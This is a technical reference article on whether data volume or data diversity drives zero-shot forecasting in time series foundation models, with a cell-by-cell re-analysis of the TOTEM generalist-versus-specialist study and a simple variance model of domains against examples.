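# Data diversity or data volume: what drives zero-shot generalisation in foundation models, with time series as the test case

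## The question, and how volume and diversity are counted

A foundation model is a neural network trained once on a large corpus and then used on data outside it. The best-known examples are language models. Since about 2023 researchers have also built foundation models for time series, which are sequences of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity use or daily sales. Forecasting used to require a separate model for each application, and Wen, Gifford and colleagues point out in *Beyond the leaderboard* that each model needed its own data, tuning and expert. A time series foundation model forecasts any series from its recent history, without retraining.

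Zero-shot forecasting is a demanding test of such a model. The test series come from a dataset not used in training, and the model gets no further training before it forecasts them. An in-domain test is easier because the test data are a held-out part of a dataset or field the model trained on.

Some models forecast well zero-shot, and it is not obvious why. The cause may be the number of training examples, their variety, or the presence of examples that happen to resemble the test data. The answer affects which data is worth collecting. An electricity company that can afford to double its training data could add more readings from the meters it already has, but it might do better with readings from unrelated fields, or from meters like those of the customers it is about to serve.

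### From a corpus to a forecast

A public dataset records hourly pedestrian counts from 66 street sensors in Melbourne, starting in May 2009. In *Lag-Llama*, Rasul, Ashok and colleagues (2023) kept this dataset out of training and used it as a zero-shot test for their model of the same name. The model is a small transformer (the network design behind most language models) with about 2.4 million parameters. They pretrained it on 20 other datasets containing 7,965 series in total, including road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, Uber pickups in New York, household electricity use in London, Australian wind power and a daily count of sunspots going back to 1818.

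During pretraining, the training program picks a series from the corpus and cuts out a stretch of it, called a window. The network receives the earlier readings in the window and outputs a probability distribution for the next one. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the reading that actually came next. After many rounds on many series, the parameters encode regularities that recur across the corpus, such as daily cycles or the tendency of a spike to fade.

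Lag-Llama's parameters stay fixed when it forecasts the Melbourne sensor. The model receives the most recent hours of counts, together with older values at set distances back in time, and outputs a distribution for the next hour. A program draws one value from that distribution, appends it to the history and repeats the process until the path is 48 hours long. A hundred paths give a range of possible futures. Newer models take fewer steps. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a Google model that groups readings into patches of 32, treats each patch as one token (the unit a transformer processes) and produces the whole forecast in a single pass. For each future step, it returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

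One network can serve pedestrians and thermometers only because of normalisation, a rescaling of each window before it enters the network. Rasul and colleagues subtract the window's median and divide by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values:

$$x' = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{IQR}}$$

Suppose the pedestrian window has a median of 400 and an interquartile range of 600. A count of 1,000 becomes (1,000 − 400) / 600 = 1. In a temperature window with a median of 15 °C and an interquartile range of 6 °C, a reading of 21 °C also becomes 1. The network processes these rescaled numbers, and the program reverses the arithmetic to convert its output back to people or degrees. One festival day with enormous crowds barely changes the median and interquartile range, which is their advantage here over the mean and standard deviation.

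Normalisation also affects what can count as variety, because normalised training examples differ mainly in shape. Two sensors with the same daily rhythm, one on a busy street and one on a quiet street, give nearly identical examples after rescaling. Lag-Llama can retain some information about level because it also takes summary statistics of the window as inputs. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that TimesFM-3 goes further in the other direction and removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending inputs.

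### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the actual counts over four hours are 100, 120, 150 and 130, and the forecasts are 110, 110, 150 and 150. The errors, ignoring sign, are 10, 10, 0 and 20. Their average, the mean absolute error (MAE), is 10. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, which is 150, and two thirds of that comes from the miss of 20. MSE therefore gives large misses more weight. Both measures depend on the units of the data, so studies that average them over several datasets usually compute them on normalised values.

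The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units by dividing by the error of a naive rule. For a series with a seasonal cycle of *m* steps, the rule repeats the value from one cycle earlier:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE of the forecast}}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\left|x_i - x_{i-m}\right|$$

The denominator *Q* is the naive rule's MAE over the history, the *n* readings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. If copying yesterday's count for the same hour misses by 25 people on average, the forecast above has a MASE of 10/25 = 0.4. A value below 1 means the forecast's average error was smaller than the naive rule's on the history. The denominator can be unreliable when the history is short. In one of the seasonal processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, with a 12-step cycle, the denominator's standard deviation across repeated runs was 33% of its mean when the history had 24 readings,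 and 9% when it had 200.

A forecast that gives a range of outcomes needs a different score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution, written as a cumulative probability *F*, with the value *y* that occurred:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

The bracketed term with the 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual value. The score is small when the forecast distribution is narrow and centred near the actual value, and it grows as the distribution becomes too wide or off-centre. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error.

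For a model that returns quantiles, the CRPS can be approximated using the pinball loss. Suppose the 90th-percentile forecast is 200 people. If 250 arrive, the loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45, and if 150 arrive it is 0.1 × 50 = 5, because actual values should exceed the 90th percentile only one time in ten. Averaging this loss over all quantile levels and doubling it gives the CRPS. Published scores are usually also divided by the size of the actual values, so that they can be compared across datasets with different units.

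On the Melbourne pedestrian dataset, Lag-Llama scored a CRPS of 0.285 zero-shot and 0.227 after further training on that dataset. Methods that Rasul and colleagues fitted directly to the dataset ranged from 0.223 for the best neural network to 1.817 for a classical statistical method. Zero-shot forecasting was usable but not the best available. The most similar data in the corpus were freeway traffic and taxi-like pickups. Researchers now compare models mostly on collections of datasets, most commonly GIFT-Eval, which has 97 test cases from seven domains and uses MASE and CRPS.

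### Counting volume

Claims that a model trained on "more data" can refer to several units. Suppose a city has 100 sensors and each has recorded 10,000 hourly readings, which takes nearly fourteen months. That is 100 series and 1 million time points. The number of training examples depends on how the training program cuts the windows. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, give the general rule. A series of length *T*, a window of length *W* and a stride *S*, the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next, yield

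$$\left\lfloor \frac{T-W}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

windows, where the brackets mean rounding down. With windows of 100 readings and a stride of 1, each sensor gives 10,000 − 100 + 1 = 9,901 windows, and the city gives 990,100. With a stride of 100 the windows no longer overlap, each sensor gives 100 of them, and the city gives 10,000.

| Unit | The same 100 sensors |
|---|---|
| Series | 100 |
| Time points | 1,000,000 |
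| Windows of length 100, stride 1 | 990,100 |
| Windows of length 100, no overlap | 10,000 |
| Tokens, one per time point | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens, one per full patch of 32 | 31,200 |

The counts for the two strides differ by a factor of 99, although both come from the same sensor data. Neighbouring windows at stride 1 share 99 of their 100 readings, so they are far from independent examples.

Published figures mix these units freely. Rasul and colleagues put their corpus at around 352 million "data windows (tokens)", but their appendix defines these as windows of length one, which makes them time points. Multivariate data, where several quantities (variates) such as temperature, wind and pressure are recorded at the same times, cause a larger discrepancy. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the open archive LOTSA in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*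 and counted 27.6 billion observations in it. Shao and colleagues count 231 billion in the same archive by counting each variate separately. Figures also differ for GIFT-Eval Pretrain, a subset of LOTSA. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) gives it 3.25 million series and 230 billion observations, whereas the 2.5 million series that *EIDOS* (2026) takes from it contain only 23 billion time points. Leaving out about a quarter of the series cannot explain this tenfold difference, which probably comes from how variates are counted.

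The training budget is the number of tokens or windows that a model processes in training, including repeats, and it can be larger or smaller than the corpus. The original TimeMoE, a forecasting model from 2024, processed 419 billion tokens in training, while its corpus, Time-300B, has 309 billion time points.

The largest open corpora, including Time-300B and the raw data behind BLAST (321 billion observations), now hold around 300 billion time points. *EIDOS* released a corpus of over 170 billion time points in 2026, more than a third of them synthetic. Corpora that include companies' own data are bigger. TimesFM-3 was trained on more than 1 trillion time points, and the survey *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the corpus of Toto, a model from the monitoring company Datadog, at over 2 trillion, about three quarters of them proprietary.

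### Counting diversity

Volume has units, but researchers measure diversity in several ways that need not agree. The simplest measure is the number of domains, the fields from which the series come. LOTSA covers nine, including energy and healthcare. This count ignores how much each domain contributes. By Woo and colleagues' figures, energy supplies 59% of LOTSA's observations, transport 18%, climate 15% and healthcare 0.01%. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count species, and often report an "effective number", the inverse of the sum of the squared shares. LOTSA's effective number of domains is about 2.5, whereas it would be 9 if all nine domains contributed equally.

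Domain labels are also a poor guide to what the series look like. Rasul and colleagues describe a domain as just a label for grouping datasets. Shao and colleagues show two traffic datasets with different patterns, and two series within one dataset that also differ.

Counting datasets is finer, but the count depends on how the data was packaged. LOTSA has 105 datasets. *FlowState* (2025) lists 15.7 billion hourly energy readings for one of them, Buildings900K, which is 57% of Woo and colleagues' total for LOTSA. Packaging can also inflate the count. Four popular benchmark datasets, ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2, come from two electricity transformers, each recorded at both hourly and 15-minute intervals.

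A more principled measure is the number of generating systems, meaning the distinct mechanisms that produce the series. In a simulation, the experimenter knows this number exactly. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 test series from nine processes, including logistic growth and intermittent demand, with 200 series for each process at each of four lengths. Generating more series from the same processes would have increased the volume but not the number of systems. Real data rarely allow such a count. For example, it is unclear whether Melbourne's 66 sensors observe one system or 66. Even simulations can be ambiguous. The corpus behind *EIDOS* contains 15.7 million synthetic series from a generator that draws random networks of cause and effect. A researcher could defend counting the generator as one system or counting each distinct network separately.

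The remaining approach ignores where a series came from and looks at its statistical patterns. Lag-Llama offers a worked example. Rasul and colleagues used catch22, a set of 22 quickly computable features that its inventors had selected from a much larger library because they were good at telling classes of time series apart. One of them measures how fast a series' correlation with its own past dies away, another the longest run of values above the average. The procedure has four steps:

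1. Compute the 22 features for the series in each pretraining dataset.
2. Average them within each dataset, so that each dataset becomes one list of 22 numbers.
3. Standardise each feature across datasets, so that features with large values do not dominate.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the datasets differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and plot each dataset at its position on these two axes.

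The standardised features form a matrix *Z* with 20 rows, one per pretraining dataset, and 22 columns. The first component is the unit vector *w*₁ that maximises the variance of *Zw*₁, and the second is the unit vector *w*₂, perpendicular to *w*₁, that maximises the variance of *Zw*₂. Projecting a dataset's row onto these two vectors gives its coordinates on a plot, where a corpus of similar datasets would form a tight cluster. Rasul and colleagues found that the points spread along both axes and that datasets from different domains tended to form separate clusters. They concluded that combining domains makes a corpus more diverse.

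That supports using domain labels as a rough guide to statistical patterns. It does not show that diversity improves forecasts, because Rasul and colleagues trained no model on a less diverse corpus for comparison. They assume the benefit, based on work on language models. The plot also shows every dataset as one point, whatever its size, so the sunspot dataset, a single series, counts as much as the London smart meter dataset, which covers 5,560 households. In training, Rasul and colleagues weighted datasets by their number of series. London has 5,560 of the 7,965 series, so roughly 70% of the training windows would have come from that one dataset, a much less even spread than the plot suggests.

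Measuring diversity by generating system and by statistical pattern can also give different results. Six of Lag-Llama's 20 pretraining datasets come from one source, a record of Huawei's cloud service, and track quantities such as CPU usage, memory usage and memory limit for the service's functions. They count as six datasets but only one domain and one source. Some are much harder to forecast than others, which suggests that their patterns differ. On memory limit, several methods reached a CRPS that rounds to 0.0000, as one would expect if the limit hardly ever changes, whereas on CPU usage no method got below 0.08. A researcher using statistical features would therefore probably find much more variety in these six datasets than one counting sources.

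Shao and colleagues build on the same idea in BLAST. They replace catch22 with seven statistical properties and use the resulting map to choose training data as well as describe it.

### Three questions in one

Whether volume or diversity drives zero-shot forecasting is really three questions, each about changing one thing while the others stay put.

If the city let its 100 sensors run for another fourteen months, it would learn the effect of more data at fixed diversity. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) makes this comparison on a larger scale, using training subsets of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion time points that draw on the same pool of 39 datasets in seven domains and have similar diversity. How similar their diversity is depends on the measure, because a balanced mix of domains can stay the same at every size while the smallest subset contains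 far fewer distinct series.

To test the effect of more diversity at fixed volume, the city would keep the total at 1 million time points but replace 90 of its sensors with series from nine unrelated systems, ten from each. Each of the ten systems, including the city's own, would then contribute 100,000 time points, so the network would train on a wider range of patterns but with less data on each. A gain under these conditions would be stronger evidence that diversity helps than a gain from adding the nine systems to the existing data.

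Two corpora with equal volume and diversity can still differ in type. Ten transport systems and ten energy systems can have the same number of time points and the same spread in feature space, yet one set may prepare a model better for pedestrian counts in Melbourne. The effect of type depends on the target, and the corpus that is better for pedestrian counts may be worse for wind farms. Volume and diversity are properties of the corpus alone, so researchers who test on only one kind of series can easily mistake an effect of type for an effect of diversity.

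Outside controlled experiments, corpora seldom change in only one of these respects. Developers enlarge them by adding new sources, and each source brings extra time points, new patterns and a particular kind of content. The training data for Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 combines GIFT-Eval Pretrain with the training part of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, mixtures of existing series, synthetic series and the company's own cloud monitoring data. By its developers' count, these additions increase the number of series elevenfold, from 3.25 million to 36 million, but the number of observations by only 28%, from 230 billion to about 295 billion. They also raise the share of synthetic and cloud data. If the new model forecasts better than one trained on GIFT-Eval Pretrain alone, any of these changes could be responsible.

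Different measures of diversity can even change in opposite directions. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports more monitoring data than Toto 1.0 used, from a broader set of sources. But Toto 1.0 also trained on public datasets, whereas the real data for Toto 2.0 come only from Datadog's own computer systems. These real data make up 42.5% of the training mix, and the other 57.5% is synthetic data from a new generator whose output is rich in abrupt changes and long-range dependence. The real data became less diverse by domain label, but the whole mix may have become more diverse in its statistical patterns.

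*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* attributes the benefit of synthetic series to the greater variety of patterns they add to training. That may be right, but adding synthetic series also makes the corpus larger and changes the type of data in it, so the benefit may not come from diversity alone.

Comparisons between finished models are harder still to interpret, because the models differ in more than their data. Two of the baselines in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) show this. YingLong has 300 million parameters and accepts 8,192 past readings, while FlowState has 9.1 million and accepts 2,048, and they were trained on different corpora. Wen and colleagues tested how much of the recent progress is due to architecture by training a plain transformer on public data with a careful recipe. It matched or slightly beat several specialised designs on GIFT-Eval. They attributed its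 performance to the pretraining data, the way training hides parts of the series and the length of history the model accepts. This suggests that much of the progress comes from data and training rather than architecture, but they did not identify which property of the data was responsible.

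## One generalist against two specialists: the TOTEM comparison

A cleaner way to study the effect of data is to keep one model design and change only what it trains on. *TOTEM* (Talukder, Yue and Gkioxari, 2024) did this in an experiment called a "Dataset Size Study", which compared one generalist with two specialists to test whether the model forecast unseen data well because its training set was large or because the samples in it were diverse. The experiment takes up one paragraph and an appendix table, and its numbers don't fully support its conclusions, but it put the question of volume against diversity in the form that this reference examines.

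### How TOTEM forecasts

TOTEM stands for "TOkenized Time Series EMbeddings". The model has two parts, which its developers train one after the other. The first is a tokenizer, which turns a stretch of readings into a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. For forecasting it works as follows:

1. A program normalises a window of 96 readings from one sensor.
2. An encoder, a small convolutional network, compresses the window by a factor of four, into 24 vectors of 64 numbers each.
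3. The tokenizer replaces each vector *z* with the nearest entry in a codebook of 256 learned vectors, *c*₁ to *c*₂₅₆:

$$\hat{z} = c_\ell, \qquad \ell = \arg\min_i \lVert z - c_i \rVert^2$$

4. A decoder converts the 24 codebook entries back into 96 readings. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the codebook together so that the reconstruction comes close to the original.

The codebook becomes a set of short waveform shapes, each representing about four time steps. The tokenizer works on normalised windows from one sensor at a time, so the same entries can represent readings from a freeway or a river.

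The tokenizer then stays fixed, and a four-layer transformer learns to forecast from the 24 tokens. It outputs the future in normalised form, $\bar{y}$, while a separate small network predicts the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* needed to restore the units:

$$y = \sigma \bar{y} + \mu$$

The tokenizer has about 345,000 parameters and the transformer about 1.6 million. On a single A100 graphics processor, the generalist's tokenizer trained in an hour and a half and its transformer in about a day. A model that takes so little compute can be retrained from scratch on different data, as the comparison requires.

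### Three training sets and five test sets

The generalist trained on seven datasets: road traffic, electricity use, weather, and the four ETT datasets from two electrical transformers. The specialists trained on the two largest of these, one each.

| Model | Sensors | Time steps per sensor | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic specialist | 862 | 17,544 | 10.2 million |
| Electricity specialist | 321 | 26,304 | 5.8 million |
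| Generalist | all seven datasets | varies | 17.6 million |

The examples are overlapping windows. In Traffic, the 70% of each sensor's record used for training has about 12,300 hourly readings and yields about 11,800 examples, so nearly every hour starts a new one.

Talukder and colleagues tested all three models on five datasets that none of them had trained on. Two are recordings from electrodes inside the human skull, Neuro2 with 72 sensors and Neuro5 with 106, sampled every 0.002 seconds. The other three are single daily series: the flow of the Saugeen River, births in the United States, and sunspots. No test set shares a sampling rate with a training set. The models always receive 96 readings, which cover four days of traffic, about a fifth of a second of brain activity, or just over three months of births.

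Each model forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead, and the results table gives MSE and MAE for each horizon, averaged over three training runs. Five datasets, four horizons and two error measures give 40 comparisons. The generalist had the lowest error in 34 of them (85.0%), the electricity specialist in 5 (12.5%) and the traffic specialist in 1 (2.5%).

A share of first places shows how often a model wins but not by how much. The MSE averaged over the 20 combinations of dataset and horizon is 0.830 for the generalist, 0.872 for the traffic specialist and 0.883 for the electricity specialist. The generalist's error is about 5% lower than the traffic specialist's and 6% lower than the electricity specialist's, a consistent but modest advantage. The traffic specialist also has a lower average error than the electricity specialist, although it took fewer first places.

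The generalist did best, as expected. Of the two specialists, the one trained on electricity outperformed the one trained on traffic, with a little over half as many examples. In the text, Talukder and colleagues call this "some preliminary evidence" that more data is not enough for generalisation and that the types of data are also crucial. In the figure caption, they make the stronger claim that the result "confirms that dataset diversity may be more important than dataset scale", and they refer to diversity instead of types of data. But each specialist was trained on a single domain, so the two are equally diverse by number of domains, and that number cannot explain the difference between them.

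### Why the generalist's win is ambiguous

The generalist had the most domains, but it also had the most data, with 1.7 times as many examples as the traffic specialist and 3 times as many as the electricity specialist. Diversity and volume would therefore explain its win equally well. Separating them would have required at least one more model, such as a generalist trained on a mixed sample of 10.2 million examples, the size of the traffic set. If that smaller generalist still beat the traffic specialist, volume could not explain the win.

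The generalist's training data is also less diverse than its seven datasets suggest. Traffic supplies 58% of the examples and electricity 33%, so about 91% come from the specialists' training sets. Weather and the ETT datasets together add only 1.6 million examples. The effective number of datasets, calculated as for the LOTSA archive, is about 2.2.

One simple account of its win would be that a pooled training set contains whichever source suits a given target. The generalist would then forecast about as well as the better of the two specialists on each test set. The average MSE over the four horizons shows that it usually did better than that:

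| Test set | Generalist | Traffic specialist | Electricity specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro2 | 1.106 | 1.180 | 1.247 |
| Neuro5 | 0.474 | 0.519 | 0.529 |
| River flow | 1.195 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| US births | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.835 |
| Sunspots | 0.537 | 0.590 | 0.575 |

The generalist's error is 6% to 9% lower than the better specialist's on the neural recordings and sunspots, 2% lower on river flow, and no lower on births. Pooling therefore helped more than just choosing the better of the two sources would have. The gain could come from the larger number of examples, the combination of traffic and electricity patterns, or the small amount of weather and ETT data, which includes the only series sampled more often than once an hour.

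Every forecasting tokenizer trained for 15,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples, or about 61 million examples counting repeats. That is roughly 3.5 passes through the generalist's data, 6 through the traffic data and 11 through the electricity data. Because its dataset was larger, the generalist's tokenizer repeated examples fewer times within the same training budget.

The same ambiguity appears in *TimeNet* (2026), which tests whether more diverse data improves performance on questions about time series, such as heart and sleep recordings. It compares models trained on each of four datasets separately with models trained on all four, using the same architecture and training configuration. The pooled training set is again larger as well as more varied.

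### Electricity against traffic, cell by cell

The conclusion about the specialists rests on 5 first places for the electricity specialist against 1 for the traffic specialist. These counts leave out the 34 cells that the generalist won, even though both specialists have scores there too. The counts are also fragile. The traffic specialist's only first place is on river flow, where its MSE is 1.232 and the generalist's is 1.237, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across training runs. Four of the electricity specialist's five first places come from a single dataset, births, at the two longest horizons. The fifth is also on river flow and also narrow, with an MAE of 0.579 against 0.582.

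A direct comparison of the two specialists uses all 40 cells. The following count is this reference's own, made from the scores in the appendix of Talukder and colleagues:

| Test set | Electricity lower on MSE | Electricity lower on MAE | Cells won, electricity to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Neuro5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 to 6 |
| River flow | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 5 to 3 |
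| US births | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6 to 2 |
| Sunspots | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 to 0 |
| All | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 22 to 18 |

Electricity and traffic are nearly even here, despite the five-to-one ratio in first places. Electricity wins 22 cells and traffic 18. They win 10 each on MSE, and electricity leads 12 to 8 on MAE. Their average errors are also close, with traffic lower on MSE (0.872 against 0.883) and electricity lower on MAE (0.655 against 0.660).

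The two specialists are nearly tied overall, but they do well on different targets. The traffic specialist wins 13 of the 16 cells on neural recordings, while the electricity specialist wins 19 of the 24 on river flow, births and sunspots. Random variation between training runs does not explain this split. The gap in error is smaller than the specialists' standard deviations across runs in only one of the 40 cells, Neuro2 at 96 steps, and it is often much larger in the others. At 720 steps on Neuro2, for example, the traffic specialist has an MSE of 1.117 and the electricity specialist 1.234, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.005.

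Whether the traffic or the electricity model does better depends on the test set. This suggests that the difference comes from how well the type of training data matches the target, rather than from the data's volume or diversity. The traffic model would be ahead on all five test sets if the number of examples decided the outcome, and the electricity model would be if its data were simply better.

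The match is inferred from the scores, without any measurement of how similar the training and test sets are, and it is not obvious why hourly road traffic should suit brain recordings sampled 500 times a second. River flow fits the pattern only partly. The electricity specialist has the lower MAE at every horizon, but the traffic specialist has the lower MSE at three of the four. MSE gives more weight to large errors, so the electricity specialist was probably closer on ordinary days and further off on some extreme ones.

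In the first version of the paper, posted in February 2024, Talukder and colleagues wrote that they had expected traffic to beat electricity because it had 4.4 million more examples. They offered two possible explanations for the unexpected result. The first was that electricity is more similar than traffic to the test sets as a group, including the neural recordings. The cell count supports this for the daily series but contradicts it for the neural recordings. The second was that longer records might help more than additional sensors, since each electricity sensor has three years of hourly readings and each traffic sensor has two. If longer records helped in general, that would not explain why electricity loses on the neural recordings, although length could still contribute to its lead elsewhere. The version that a machine learning journal accepted in December 2024 omits both explanations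 and keeps the shorter remark about types of data.

The overall winner also depends on which test sets are included. Three of the five are daily series, where electricity does well. If there were three neural recordings and two daily series instead, and the win rates stayed the same, traffic would win about 23 of the 40 cells. The 40 cells are also not independent, because MSE and MAE score the same forecasts, the horizons overlap, and both neural datasets come from the same collection of recordings. A significance test that treated them as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence.

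Adding test sets would still leave only two training sets to compare. Traffic and electricity differ in the number of examples, the number of sensors, the length of the records, the field and the shapes in the data. Any of these could explain a difference between the two models, and a single pair of datasets cannot show which one does. Even a 40 to 0 win for electricity would have shown only that a smaller training set can beat a larger one, not how often that happens. Traffic also has only 1.8 times as many examples as electricity, so a difference in the type of data could easily hide a real benefit of volume.

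A stronger version of this comparison would train specialists on a dozen or more sources, with each training set cut to several sizes, and check whether size or source better predicts the error on each target. It would have to train its models from scratch, as TOTEM did, instead of starting from existing foundation models, because *Toto 2.0* notes that Electricity, Traffic and Weather have been in pretraining corpora for years.

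### The generalist on its own training domains

Besides zero-shot performance, Talukder and colleagues tested how pooling affects forecasts in the domains that a model trained on. For each of the seven training datasets, they compared the generalist with that dataset's specialist on held-out data from the same dataset. Each dataset has eight cells, one for each combination of four horizons and two error measures. The right-hand column below shows the same comparison for their main baseline, a GPT-2-based forecaster with about 89 million parameters, which they also trained both as a generalist and as specialists.

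| Dataset | Cells won by the TOTEM generalist | Cells won by the GPT-2 generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Electricity | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Weather | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| ETTm1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| ETTm2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| ETTh1 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| ETTh2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8, with 1 tie |

TOTEM's generalist beat the specialists in 14 of 16 cells on the two largest datasets and lost in 37 of 40 on the five small ones. Its average MSE was about 3% lower on traffic and 2% lower on electricity. Some of its losses were much larger, such as on ETTm2 at 720 steps, where its MSE was 0.588 against the specialist's 0.426.

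Talukder and colleagues found the gains puzzling, since a specialist trains on exactly the kind of data it is tested on. They noticed that the gains occurred where the training sets were largest, and asked whether the smaller datasets act as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting accidental details of the traffic or electricity data. They left this question for later work. Volume could also explain the gains, because pooling gave the traffic forecaster 7.4 million more examples, most of them from the electricity data.

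TOTEM also tested a mixed model, which used the generalist's codebook, learned from all seven datasets, but a separate transformer for each dataset. On traffic and electricity it scored almost the same as the specialists. At 96 steps on traffic, for instance, the MSE was 0.523 for the specialist, 0.521 for the mixed model and 0.507 for the generalist. Most of the generalist's gain therefore came from training the transformer on pooled data rather than from sharing the codebook. Pooled training also explains the generalist's losses on weather and the ETT datasets, where the mixed model again stayed close to the specialists. One plausible reason is that a small transformer whose training examples are 91% traffic and electricity adapts mainly to those two.

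The GPT-2 results count against regularisation as a general explanation. With 89 million parameters, the GPT-2 model has more capacity to overfit than TOTEM's transformer, so it should gain more from regularisation. Yet its generalist lost to the specialists in all 16 cells on traffic and electricity, with errors about 2% to 5% higher. The two designs differ in more than size, so regularisation could still explain TOTEM's results. But the in-domain benefit of pooling depends on the model as well as the data.

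## What learning theory predicts

The TOTEM comparison changed the number of datasets and the number of examples at the same time. Statistical theory can separate the two by treating data collection as sampling in two stages. The collector draws *N* domains at random from a population, then draws *n* examples from each. Diversity is *N*, and volume is the total number of examples, *Nn*. A domain can be a field, a dataset or a single generating system.

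### Two sources of error

Suppose a model has to learn one number *μ* that describes the whole population, such as the average strength of the daily cycle. Domain *i* deviates from it by an amount *a*ᵢ, which has variance *T* across the population. Each example adds its own noise *e*ᵢⱼ, with variance *S*:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

The estimate of *μ* is the average of all *Nn* examples. Every example from a domain carries the same deviation, so these deviations cancel only across the *N* domains and leave a variance of *T*/*N*. The noise differs from example to example and leaves *S*/(*Nn*). If all these quantities are independent, the variances add:

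$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{T}{N} + \frac{S}{Nn}$$

With *T* = 1, *S* = 4, ten domains and 1,000 examples from each, the variance is 1/10 + 4/10,000 = 0.1004. Doubling the examples per domain lowers it only to 0.1002. Using twenty domains with 500 examples from each keeps the volume at 10,000 and lowers the variance to 0.0504. Nearly all the original variance comes from sampling only ten domains, so unlimited data from those ten would still leave 0.1.

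Other values reverse the result. All the cases below start with ten domains:

| Case | *T* | *S* | *n* | Variance | Twice the examples per domain | Twice the domains, same volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.1004 | 0.1002 | 0.0504 |
| Few examples per domain | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| High noise | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Little variation between domains | 0.001 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00030 | 0.00045 |

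Doubling the examples per domain reduces the variance by *S*/(2*Nn*), and doubling the domains at fixed volume reduces it by *T*/(2*N*). Adding volume therefore helps more when *n* is smaller than *S*/*T*, which is 4 examples per domain in the first row and 10,000 in the noisy case. This comparison slightly favours volume, because doubling the examples uses twice as much data. In this model, adding domains at a fixed volume never raises the variance.

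In practice, new domains cost money to find and clean. If adding one costs as much as collecting *c* more examples, the best use of a fixed budget is to take √(*cS*/*T*) examples from each domain. For *c* = 100 and the values in the first row, that is 20 examples. If domains differed less, with *T* = 0.01, it would be 200.

Real corpora are also unbalanced. When domain *i* supplies a share *p*ᵢ of the examples, the between-domain part of the variance becomes *T*Σ*p*ᵢ², which is *T* divided by the effective number of domains. TOTEM's generalist trained on seven datasets, but their effective number was about 2.2, so under this model its between-domain variance would be about three times that of an even mix of seven. Sampling domains evenly during training can remove some of this excess, but it repeats the small domains more often.

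Zero-shot error includes a new domain's own deviation from *μ* as well as the variance of the estimated *μ*. A model that predicts the estimated *μ* for a new domain therefore has an expected squared error of *T* + *T*/*N* + *S*/(*Nn*). In the worked example this is 1.1004, and doubling the number of domains at fixed volume lowers it to 1.0504, a reduction of less than 5%. A forecaster also sees some history from the new series. If it had four independent readings and gave their average the same weight as the estimated *μ*, its expected squared error would be 0.525 with ten training domains and 0.513 with twenty. A model that can learn more from the history depends less on what it learned about the average domain in pretraining.

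### Correlated readings

The calculation assumes that the *n* examples from a domain are independent, and neighbouring readings in a time series are not. In a first-order autoregressive series, each reading equals *r* times the previous one plus fresh noise, so readings *k* steps apart have a correlation of *r*ᵏ. For a long series, the variance of the mean is approximately

$$\frac{S}{n}\left(1 + 2r + 2r^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{S}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

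The series is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent readings, its effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With *r* = 0.95 the fraction is 0.05/1.95, or 1 in 39, so 1,000 readings count as about 26 independent ones. In the worked example the variance rises from 0.1004 to 0.1156. Doubling the readings lowers it to 0.1078, and doubling the domains at fixed volume lowers it to 0.0656. Adding domains still helps more, but correlation has raised the value of extra readings. Doubling the readings is now the better choice below 156 readings per domain, up from 4.

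This discount applies to the mean, which matters little to a forecaster that normalises each window. The correlation *r* is more useful for forecasting, and it is easier to estimate when it is strong. The usual estimate of *r* has a variance of about (1 − *r*²)/*n*, which at *r* = 0.95 is less than a tenth of its value for independent readings. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) proves more generally that, for squared loss, the leading term of the error does not depend directly on the mixing time, which is roughly how long a series takes to become nearly independent of its past.

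Having many separate series helps too. In *Learning from many trajectories*, Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) studied linear regression on sequences of correlated examples. They found that efficiency changes once there are more sequences than dimensions in each example. If the sequences restart regularly, the error eventually behaves as if every example were independent. Correlation within series is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a large corpus as mostly redundant.

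### How many domains, and how many examples from each

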